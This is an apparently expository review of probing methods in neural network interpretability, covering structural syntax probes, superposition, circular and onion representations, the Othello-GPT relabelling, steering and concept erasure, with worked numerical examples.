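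The better measure depends on the claim. If the claim is that the tree can be recovered from the layer, the parser's higher score is the relevant measure, and the structural probe underestimates what the layer holds. Hewitt and Manning made the stricter claim that the distance between every pair of words is a property of the space, which the parser does not test. They had predicted that a more powerful probe would parse better, and described their own as a test of one specific hypothesis.

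### Sentences made of nonsense words

Grammar and meaning usually go together, so a probe might link "dogs" to "chase" because dogs often chase things. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem. They replaced words in ordinary sentences with invented ones that had the same part of speech and a suitable ending. The syntax trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on grammar should have done equally well on both kinds of sentence.

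Every probe did worse on them. For probes trained with the parser's loss, the share of links recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, though the probe on BERT still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. The structural probe was scored by distance correlation. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for a chain of neighbouring words.

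This result is at least partly a failure of premise 3, because the probes used meaning as well as grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes were trained only on real sentences, where meaning was a useful cue. Training them on nonsense sentences might have produced a matrix that relied on grammar alone. The invented words were also new to the networks, so the activations may have been unusual in other ways.

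### The kernel probe

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the squared distance with distances derived from kernels, the similarity formulas that random features approximate. Their probes have the same number of weights as the linear one. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the squared distance between two words becomes

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²),

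where σ sets the scale. The table gives the percentage of links recovered from multilingual BERT.

| Language | Linear | Polynomial kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 50.1 | 61.0 |
| English | 58.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 57.1 | 63.1 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 67.6 | 71.9 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 54.4 | 57.0 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 55.3 | 61.7 |

The RBF kernel with a penalty on B did significantly better than the linear probe in all six languages. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. They also point out that the kernel resembles the formula for attention, so a later layer could use such distances.

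The formula weakens this conclusion. The RBF distance increases whenever ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² increases, so for any given B, the linear probe and the RBF probe rank the pairs of words in the same order. A minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so both probes recover the same tree. The RBF probe must have done better because training found a better B. The likely reason, according to White and colleagues, is that the RBF distance cannot exceed a fixed limit, so training mostly fits nearby words, and distant ones have little effect. The distance correlation, which covers all pairs, fell in English, Finnish and Korean.

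Like the parser, the comparison therefore shows that the loss affects how many links a linear map recovers. The polynomial kernel is a better test of nonlinear encoding, because it multiplies combinations of neurons and can change the order of the distances. It did better than the linear probe in English and Tamil but worse in the other four languages.

### Which links the probe gets right

Recent studies have broken down the overall score to see where the probes fail. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, then tested them on ordinary sentences and on 80,000 sentences built to vary one feature at a time. Overall, the probes were far more accurate than raw distances between activations, but their accuracy fell as words got farther apart in the sentence. Putting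 adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points at a distance of three words.

Links deep in the tree were also harder to recover. The predictability of the words made little difference. This is consistent with the Jabberwocky results, since an unexpected word still has a meaning, unlike an invented one.

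One extra noun was enough to mislead the probes. In "The mouse by the cat moves", they tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse". The Stanford NLP Group had shown examples in which a probe on BERT-large kept subject and verb close despite several nouns between them. The larger test suggests that the probes often fail to do this, though less often on BERT than on the other models.

Diego-Simón and colleagues list several possible causes. The probe may be biased because most links in the training data join neighbouring words. The models may also encode syntax along a curved surface, or they may not represent the tree accurately. Whatever the cause, the distance measured by the probe partly reflects how far apart the words are in the sentence.

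How well a probe recovers a link also depends on the grammatical relation. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used probes with 64 rows and calculated the share of links recovered for each of 42 grammatical relations. Passive auxiliaries and set phrases were among the easiest to recover. Adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", were among the hardest, although they were about as common as passive auxiliaries.

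In BERT-base, the usual distance between the linked words and the variety of meaning among the heads together predicted about 74% of the variation between relations. With distance held constant, each extra bit of variety among the heads went with a drop of about 8 percentage points. The pattern was similar in four other models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, but did not appear in a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words.

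If a network stored "object of" as a separate variable, the probe should recover the link equally well for every verb. Vigneaux and colleagues treat the effect as a measure of how far the representation falls short of abstract grammar. However, the effect is a correlation across 42 relations, and they trained only one probe per layer.

The probe's score also poorly predicts how well a model handles grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared 32 models on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. The share of links the probe recovered explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant. It was significant for one of 13 grammatical phenomena, agreement between a pronoun and its antecedent. But on one of the benchmark's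 other tests, the score of a control probe trained to recover similarity of word meaning also correlated strongly with accuracy, so isolated correlations of this kind are weak evidence.

Even a perfect score would leave out much of the grammar, because distances don't give the direction or label of a link. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", for example, have trees of the same shape. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell count just over a billion directed trees with labelled links for five words, compared with 125 undirected trees without labels. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) therefore adds the angle of B(h_i − h_j), which can indicate the type and direction of a link. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that this "polar" probe lost accuracy more slowly than the distance probe as words got farther apart.

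*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) goes beyond the labels of dependency trees in another way. It trains ordinary structural probes, again with 64 rows, and compares the distances they give for a pair of words across different types of clause.

### Role-filler codes

A role-filler code shows more explicitly how one vector could hold a structure. A filler is an item such as a word, and a role is its place in the structure, such as subject or object. Each filler and each role has its own vector. Binding a filler to a role means taking the tensor product of their vectors, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The sum of these products represents the whole sentence.

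Suppose "dogs" has the filler vector (2, 1) and "cats" has (1, 2), while the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1). Leaving out the verb, "dogs chase cats" becomes

(2, 0, 1, 0) + (1, 1, 2, 2) = (3, 1, 3, 2),

and "cats chase dogs" becomes (3, 2, 3, 1). If one simply added the two word vectors, both sentences would give (3, 3).

Subtracting the second entry from the first and the fourth from the third recovers the subject. This gives (2, 1), or "dogs", for the first sentence and (1, 2), or "cats", for the second. The general rule uses one unbinding vector per role, whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. Such unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

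Unbinding is linear, so it can provide the weights of a linear probe without any training. The dot product of the recovered vector with (2, 1) gives a score for "dogs" as the subject. The same score can be computed directly from the original four numbers with the weights (2, −2, 1, −1). The weights for "cats" are (1, −1, 2, −2). For "dogs chase cats", the scores for "dogs" and "cats" are 5 and 4, so the probe picks "dogs". For the reversed sentence, they are 4 and 5, so it picks "cats".

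Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, built probes this way for real networks. They first trained an encoder to predict a network's activation vectors from the role-filler code, followed by a linear map W and an offset b. The weights of the probe for role j are then

F(u_jᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺,

where W⁺ approximately reverses W, u_j is the unbinding vector, I is the identity matrix and F contains the filler vectors of all the candidate words. They tested three language models and three models that turn sentences into single vectors, using sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The constructed probes read the subject, verb and object about as accurately as trained probes did.

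The encoder did need labels, because its input names the word in each role. The result adds a link between the probes. A trained subject probe and a trained object probe have unrelated weights, but here both come from the same filler vectors with different unbinding vectors.

A role-filler code treats each role as a separate variable and adds their contributions together, so the same change of subject should move the activation vector in the same direction in every sentence. Zhang and McCoy tested this in ModernBERT, one of the sentence-embedding models, and found an average cosine of 0.89 between these movements.

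Zhang and McCoy's encoder is a stricter test than a probe's accuracy because, like reverse predictivity, it has to predict the activations from the variables. Its R² was above 0.90 for the sentence-embedding models but only above 0.60 for the language models, so a substantial part of some language models' variance may lie outside the code. The sentences all have the same frame, with the subject as the second word, so the role of subject is confounded with that position. Zhang and McCoy leave structures that vary between sentences, such as syntax trees, to future work.

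Zhang and McCoy also trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. In some of these networks, both trained and constructed linear probes decoded certain positions poorly. Yet when they replaced a network's activation vector with the encoder's prediction, the network still produced the correct sequence 99.97% of the time on average. A role-filler code can therefore describe a layer well even where linear probes fail, because W may give different role-filler pairs overlapping directions that no weighted sum can separate.

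## Separate variables that a linear probe misses or misdescribes

In some codes, a variable has its own direction or subspace, yet a linear probe fails to read it, or reads it but misdescribes how the network stores it. A probe's failure to read a property therefore doesn't show that the network lacks a separate variable for it, though researchers sometimes draw that conclusion. Code C already showed that information can be present when a linear probe fails to read it, but that code has no direction for a.

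### More features than dimensions

The best-understood example is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced it in a network small enough to analyse in full. The input x is a list of n invented features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

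h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The network's estimate of feature i is therefore ReLU(Wᵢ·h + bᵢ). This is a linear probe along Wᵢ, with ReLU replacing negative outputs with zero. Training minimises the squared errors of these estimates, each weighted by the feature's importance Iᵢ.

Without the ReLU, the network never stores more than m features. It gives orthogonal directions to the m most important ones and drops the rest. Its loss behaves like

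Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second measures the interference between features whose directions are not orthogonal. In the linear network, an extra feature never reduces the first sum by more than it adds to the second.

The ReLU removes some interference. If feature i alone is active, with a value of 1, the error it causes in the estimate of feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)². When bⱼ is zero, a negative dot product causes no error, and a slightly negative bⱼ cancels a small positive one. This stops working when several features are active together, because their interference adds up and also distorts the estimates of the active features. Sparsity makes such inputs rare. With five features, two or more are active on 26% of inputs when S is 0.8, and on 8% when S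 is 0.9.

Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of different importance, with m = 2. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and ignored the other three. At a sparsity of 0.8, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 0.9, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

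An antipodal pair stores two features, x₁ and x₂, in the single number x₁ − x₂. A positive number indicates feature 1 and a negative number indicates feature 2. The number is 0 both when the two features are fully active and when neither is active, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell these cases apart.

Elhage and colleagues measure what share of a dimension a feature gets by dividing ‖Wᵢ‖² by the sum of the squared dot products between all the features' directions and the unit vector along Wᵢ. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a feature in an antipodal pair scores ½, and a feature in a pentagon scores ⅖. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few such fractions. Features that often occurred together tended to get orthogonal directions, while features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones. Elhage and colleagues suspect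 that some of this geometry is peculiar to their toy model, and they say it is very unclear how much of it carries over to real networks.

### Reading one feature from a pentagon

Suppose the five directions all have length 1:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (0.31, 0.95), W₃ = (−0.81, 0.59), W₄ = (−0.81, −0.59), W₅ = (0.31, −0.95).

Let each feature be either on (1) or off (0), and read feature 1 by taking the dot product with W₁, which gives the first coordinate. If at most one feature is on, the reading is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, −0.81 for features 3 and 4, and 0 when nothing is on. Any cut-off between 0.31 and 1 therefore gives a perfect probe for feature 1. The same holds for the other four features, so five linear probes can each succeed perfectly in two dimensions.

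If two features can be on at once, no linear probe can classify feature 1 correctly in every case. Features 1 and 3 together give W₁ + W₃ = (0.19, 0.59), and features 1 and 4 give W₁ + W₄ = (0.19, −0.59). A linear probe that classifies both points as "on" must also classify their midpoint, (0.19, 0), as "on". But feature 1 is off at (0, 0), where no features are on, and at (0.62, 0), where features 2 and 5 are on. The point (0.19, 0) lies between these two, so a probe that classified all four cases correctly would have to classify it as both "on" and "off".

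Feature 1 still has its own direction. Switching it on moves the activation vector by (1, 0) whatever the values of the other features, so the code is additive. A linear probe fails to read feature 1 because the other features also move the vector back and forth along that direction.

A researcher could easily overlook the failure. There are 16 ways for at most two features to be on, and the best linear probe classifies 14 of them correctly. If each feature is on for 5% of inputs, independently of the others, a probe with a cut-off of 0.65 is 99.5% accurate. It misses about a tenth of the inputs on which feature 1 is on, but the missed inputs make up only 0.5% of the data.

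The pentagon also shows why a probe can fail on new combinations. Suppose the training data contain every combination of up to two features except 1 with 3 and 1 with 4. A cut-off of 0.8 on the first coordinate then perfectly separates the training points with feature 1 on from those with it off. But W₁ + W₃ lies on the line segment between (0, 0) and W₂, two training points with feature 1 off, so any linear probe that fits the training data must classify it as "off" too. The same argument applies to W₁ + W₄, so every such probe is wrong on both held-out combinations. Additivity alone therefore doesn't guarantee transfer if the directions interfere, although in code A, which is also additive, training on three of the four combinations was enough to get the last one right.

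A nonlinear probe could do better, because the 16 points are all different and it could learn which is which. That would fail if features could take intermediate values. W₁ + W₃ equals 0.62 × W₂, so the layer's output is the same when features 1 and 3 are fully on as when feature 2 is on at 62% strength. The layer has then lost the information needed to tell the two cases apart, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, could recover it.

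### How much room linear reading needs

Two dimensions are too few for five features when two of the features can be active at once. Garg and colleagues give bounds on how many dimensions are enough for m features with at most k active: roughly k log(m/k) with a nonlinear decoder and (k²/log k) log(m/k) with linear decoders.

The number of dimensions needed grows with the square of k, the number of active features, because active features interfere with each other's readings. In d dimensions, m random directions have dot products smaller than μ once d is around (log m)/μ². The total interference on any reading is less than kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps it below a tolerance ε, which takes about k²(log m)/ε² dimensions. For a fixed k, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Linear probes can therefore read features stored in superposition as long as few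 are active at a time.

The lower bound has to hold however the vectors are arranged. Its proof starts with a table of the dot products between every feature's probe vector and every feature's representation vector. The product of a feature's own two vectors must be close to 1, but the table's rank (the number of linearly independent rows) cannot exceed d. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that such a table must have a large entry off the diagonal if its rank is too low. This also holds for any sufficiently large subset of the features, so many pairs interfere. It follows that at least 2k features interfere noticeably with some probe. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, so switching on those k together makes the reading too inaccurate. Garg and colleagues prove the same bound for features that are only on or off and probes that only have to classify them.

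In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply the two formulas to a million features with 100 active at once. They calculate that nonlinear reading needs about 920 dimensions and linear reading needs about 20,000. They conclude that a typical language model, whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries, has ample room for nonlinear reading but far too little for linear reading.

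This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The formulas leave out constant factors, and in the paper's simulations nonlinear recovery needed roughly twice the number that the formula gives. More importantly, the lower bound assumes that every probe must work on every combination of 100 features, and typical combinations are much easier than the worst one. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the interference from 99 other features at full strength has a typical size of √(99/4096), or about 0.16. A probe with a cut-off at 0.5 would give a false alarm on only about 0.07% of inputs.

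On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, that probe would look almost perfect. But if 100 of a million features are active at a time, an average feature is active on one input in 10,000, and false alarms would outnumber correct detections by more than six to one. Interference can therefore make a probe unreliable in use even if it passes the usual test.

### New combinations of familiar features

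Barin-Pacela and colleagues used simulations to test the effect of new feature combinations. Each input had k active features with random strengths between 0 and 1, and a random matrix compressed them into fewer dimensions. The task was to determine whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5. Feature 1 appeared only with features from one half of the remaining set in the training data, and only with features from the other half in the test data.

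They compared a linear probe with sparse coding, which looks for a small set of features that could have produced the activation vector. For each activation vector y, it chooses the feature values z that minimise

½‖y − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The first term demands a good reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. A classifier then makes its prediction from z. Sparse coding needs the matrix W, called the dictionary, which lists the features' directions.

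When the researchers supplied the true dictionary, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97% at every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 features. With a dictionary learned from the data, accuracy was 92% for up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With many more features, the learned dictionary no longer had the right directions and did worse than the probe.

These results confirm that a linear probe can miss a variable that the activations contain and that a suitable reader can recover. But the probe's 83% is only a partial failure, and it combines the effects of superposition and a misleading clue in the training data. Half of the possible companions appeared in training only when feature 1 was off, so their presence suggested that the answer was "no", and the test data reversed this pattern. Without superposition, a probe could have ignored the clue, because some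 weighted sum of the activations would have given the strength of feature 1 exactly. Superposition ruled out such a sum, so a probe could raise its training score by using the clue. Interference therefore makes a probe more likely to read a correlate of the label, which is the failure of premise 3.

Sparse autoencoders are the usual alternative to probes for finding features in language models. They learn a dictionary and an encoder that computes the feature values in a single step, whereas sparse coding solves a new optimization problem for each input. In the simulations, sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over probing the raw activations. The paper's two versions explain this differently. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the encoder and report that replacing it with sparse coding helps, even with the autoencoder's dictionary.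 In the other version, they report that replacing the encoder made little difference and blame the dictionary, whose directions were often badly wrong.

There is much less evidence from real language models. On eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and the autoencoder 94.6%. On Pythia-70M, sparse coding averaged 92.4% and the other two 92.2%. None of these tests held out combinations of concepts, and according to the paper, no public benchmark does. The results show that sparse coding is practical on real activations, but not how often interference makes probes fail in language models.

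### Days of the week on a circle

A variable can also have its own subspace, in which its values lie along a curve. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such variables in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the main directions of variation. In both models, the days of the week and the months of the year each lay roughly on a circle, in calendar order. The years of the twentieth century did too in GPT-2.

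Two coordinates may belong to two separate variables rather than to one two-dimensional variable. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds might be parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because its horizontal coordinate restricts its vertical one, however one rotates it.

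A network could store the day of the week as one variable with seven values, spaced equally around a circle of radius 1. The direction towards Monday then gives a score of 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the rest, so a cut-off of 0.8 separates Monday from every other day. The same works for the other six days. A researcher who trained seven probes would find all of them perfectly accurate, and might wrongly conclude that the network had seven separate variables, even though the seven directions lie in a single plane.

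Other probes on this plane would fail, because a straight line cuts a circle at most twice and so can separate only a run of neighbouring days from the rest. A probe can distinguish the weekend from weekdays, but in separating Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, it gets at best five of the seven right. Of the 128 ways to divide the days between two labels, 44 are linearly separable, the number Cover's formula gives for seven points and a boundary with an offset.

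Regression is misleading too. If the researcher numbers the days from 1 to 7 and fits a linear probe to the numbers, R² is at most 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. This suggests a noisy or partial representation, although the position on the circle determines the day exactly. Two regressions, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, would each have an R² of 1.

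These limits apply to the plane of the circle. A real activation vector has hundreds of other entries, and a linear probe can usually separate seven points in a space that large, however they are labelled. A probe for Monday, Wednesday and Friday might therefore succeed on the full vector by memorising the seven words, and there is no eighth day to test it on.

Whether a variable represented as a circle counts as linear depends on the definition. Engels and colleagues consider their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, but not in the sense of having a single direction. They propose a version of superposition in which the activation vector is a sum of many sparse features, each in its own small subspace that is nearly orthogonal to the others. This fits Olah's view of multidimensional features. A circle in its own plane is a separate variable, and a probe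 for one direction captures only part of it.

### Tokens told apart by size

Some networks store variables separately without giving them different subspaces. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read a sequence of up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat it. A GRU reads one token at a time and stores all its information about the sequence in a single activation vector.

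The larger networks, with 512 or 1,024 numbers in that vector, used a separate subspace for each position in the sequence. The smallest, with 48 or 64, used the same directions for every position and distinguished the positions by magnitude. A token contributed a long vector if it came early in the sequence and a shorter vector in the same direction if it came later. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the positions form layers of different sizes around a common centre.

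A single neuron is enough to show how this works. Suppose there are two possible tokens, 1 and −1, and the second position counts 0.4 times as much as the first.

| First token | Second token | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 |

The sign of the output gives the first token, so a linear probe recovers it perfectly. The second token alternates between 1 and −1 down the table, so no single cut-off gets more than three of the four cases right. But once the first token is known, subtracting it leaves 0.4 or −0.4, and the sign of this remainder gives the second token. The GRU decodes its memory in much the same way. It outputs the token with the largest contribution, receives that token back as its next input, removes it from memory and then outputs the next token.

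The researchers trained several probes to recover the complete sequence from the final activation vector. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

| Length of the activation vector | Linear probe | Multilayer probe | Probe that peels off one token at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 4 | 97 |
| 128 | 31 | 55 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

At length 64, the multilayer probe fails almost as badly as the linear one. A researcher who treated its score as a measure of everything the layer stores would wrongly conclude that the network had lost the sequence, because the network repeats 97% of sequences without a mistake. The score counts only sequences that are entirely correct, so a score of 1% doesn't mean that every position is unreadable. In the one-neuron example, the first token is readable throughout.

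How the network reads its own memory seems to determine which code it learns. Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence, and so could not peel off tokens this way. At length 64, a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences from these networks. Limited space also matters, because nine positions with 30 symbols each require 270 distinguishable directions if every position has its own set, while the onion code needs only 30.

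By the strict definition, the second token is not a separate variable, because it shares its direction with the first. Yet a given change to the second token moves the neuron's output by the same amount whatever the first token is. The researchers could also replace one token in the memory of the 64-number networks by adding a suitably scaled vector, and the network then produced the altered sequence 87% of the time. For practical purposes, the network stores the tokens separately, which a definition that requires separate directions fails to capture.

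Onion codes are useful mainly for memory that the network reads back in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that these codes could also arise in transformers, but did not test this.

### The right board under the wrong labels

In the best-known case of a failed linear probe, the network did store separate variables, each with its own direction, but the researchers had labelled the data with different variables. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves. To find out whether it tracked the board, the researchers trained a separate probe for each square. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that these were multilayer probes that classified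 the square as black, white or blank. They predicted the board accurately, while linear probes did poorly. The natural interpretation was that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels, from colours to "mine" and "yours". According to Lee and colleagues, this raised linear probe accuracy from 62–75% to 99%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar accuracy with the new labels, rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% in the last three.

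The colour scores probably overstate how well the linear probes identified colour. Nearly half of the squares are empty on average over a full game of 60 moves. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be about 73% accurate, so the linear probes may have read almost nothing about colour.

The new labels suit the model's task better. The model has to predict legal moves for both players, and the rules depend only on which discs belong to the player to move. With "mine" and "yours", the same weights can serve for Black and for White. Colour is then hidden from a linear probe in the same way as a in code C, but a multilayer probe can recover it. The success of the multilayer probe therefore showed that the information was present, and the mistake was to infer that the board itself had a nonlinear code. (In later experiments, changing the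 activations along the new directions altered the model's moves to match.)

A researcher can look for such a relabelling without guessing it. If a linear probe fails and a multilayer probe succeeds, the researcher can hold another variable fixed and train a linear probe on only that part of the data. For Othello, colour probes trained separately on positions with Black to move and positions with White to move should both succeed, but their directions should be nearly opposite. That pattern would indicate that the network stores the product of colour and turn. The pentagon would give different results, because each feature keeps the same direction in all conditions and only the interference changes.

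### Predicting success before an answer

A gap between linear and multilayer probes can also arise because the property has become harder to predict. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model would solve a problem, using its activations before it had written anything. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they varied how much the model reasoned before answering. They counted a mathematics problem as solved if the most frequent of the model's five answers was correct. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, averaged over three sets of problems. One predictor, a text classifier, saw only the words of the question.

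| Reasoning | Problems solved | Linear probe | Multilayer probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe's score fell by 0.14 from low to high reasoning, while the multilayer probe's fell by only 0.03. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information about success is still present at high reasoning but is less linearly separable.

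Their other results do not support this. At medium reasoning, the multilayer probe did slightly worse than the linear one, so the only evidence is a single score of 0.76. When the probes predicted the share of attempts that would succeed on a set of competition problems, the rank correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 for the linear probe and from 0.44 to 0.11 for the multilayer one. On programming problems, the linear probe did better at all three reasoning levels.

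The text classifier's score also fell as reasoning increased, although the wording of the questions stayed the same, which suggests that success came to depend less on anything visible in the question. The model also failed on fewer problems, which left fewer failures to learn from and made the scores less certain. Linear probes for how hard people find the same competition problems hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.84, 0.83 and 0.83. The weaker linear probe for success is therefore better evidence that success became harder to predict in advance than that the network began to store a separate variable nonlinearly.

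## Whether the network uses what the probe reads

A variable can have its own direction in a layer without affecting the network's output. Suppose a layer uses code A, (a, b), and every outgoing weight from the first neuron is zero. A linear probe reads a perfectly, whatever b is, but removing a from the layer wouldn't change the network's output. To find out whether a network uses a variable, a researcher has to change it and check whether the output changes.

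### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network tell the three answers apart. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

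They then trained probes for each property on other sentences. Different words carried the property in the training and test sentences. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent for a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Ordinary training pairs | Property held constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
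| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

These probes had a hidden layer of 200 neurons, so their scores don't show whether a linear probe could read the information equally well. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on the full dataset, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

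Probes can detect even a property that is pure noise for the network's task. In an artificial version of the task, a network had to determine whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and half of the strings also contained a randomly placed c. Probes detected the c well above chance, though less well in smaller networks, perhaps because those have less capacity for information the task doesn't require.

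A network can use a property that it did not need during training. If every training sentence is in the past tense, training neither encourages nor discourages the use of tense, and the network's answers on present-tense sentences might depend on tense.

### Steering

Three kinds of intervention test for use more directly. A layer with two neurons is enough to compare them:

h = (a + 3n, n).

Here a is 1 or −1, and n is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of a. The noise could be any unrelated property, such as how formal a text is. A probe that reads only the first neuron identifies a correctly 63% of the time. But the second neuron is a copy of the noise, so a probe with weights w = (1, −3) recovers a exactly. Changing a from −1 to 1 moves the activation vector by (2, 0). The best direction for reading a is therefore 72 degrees away from the direction in which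 a moves the activations.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation vector during a run:

h′ = h + αv.

The rest of the network then continues from h′. With v = (1, 0) and α = 2, steering changes a from −1 to 1 and leaves n unchanged. With the probe's weights as v, α = 0.2 is enough to change the probe's reading from −1 to 1, because it adds (0.2, −0.6). This edit also changes a from −1 to 1, but it lowers n by 0.6. If the next layer computes a from the first neuron alone, the edit has little effect, because it raises that neuron's output by 0.2 instead of 2.

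If steering along the probe's direction changes the output as expected, then shifting the activations that way is sufficient to cause the change. The network may still not rely on that direction in ordinary runs, because a large enough shift can produce the same effect through a different mechanism.

### Erasure

Erasure removes a variable from the activations. The simplest way is to subtract the part of h that lies along the probe's direction:

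h′ = h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w.

In the example, this leaves (0.9a + 3n, 0.3a + n). The old probe now always outputs 0, but a new probe can still identify a correctly 62% of the time. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the step in *Null It Out* (2020). Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, projects the activations onto the vectors that the classifier scores as zero, and repeats this on what remains until no classifier beats guessing the most common class. In the example, the second round leaves (0, 0), which removes the noise as well as a.

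Ravfogel and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on word vectors with a male or female association. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the association fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A probe with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, because INLP removes only what a linear probe can read.

A later method, least-squares concept erasure, does the same in a single step. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced it, proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation vector. The proof relies on the convexity of the probe's loss, which means that a linear probe's average loss is at least what it would be if each vector were replaced by its class average. If those averages are all equal, the replacement gives the probe the same input every time, so it can only make a constant guess.

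Among the edits that make the averages equal, LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least. Let δ be the difference between the averages of two classes, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together. If Σ is invertible, the formula for a two-valued variable reduces to

h′ = h − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ))/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

This edit measures the variable along Σ⁻¹δ and subtracts it along δ. In the example, these directions are (1, −3) and (1, 0). The edit removes a and leaves the noise unchanged, giving (3n, n).

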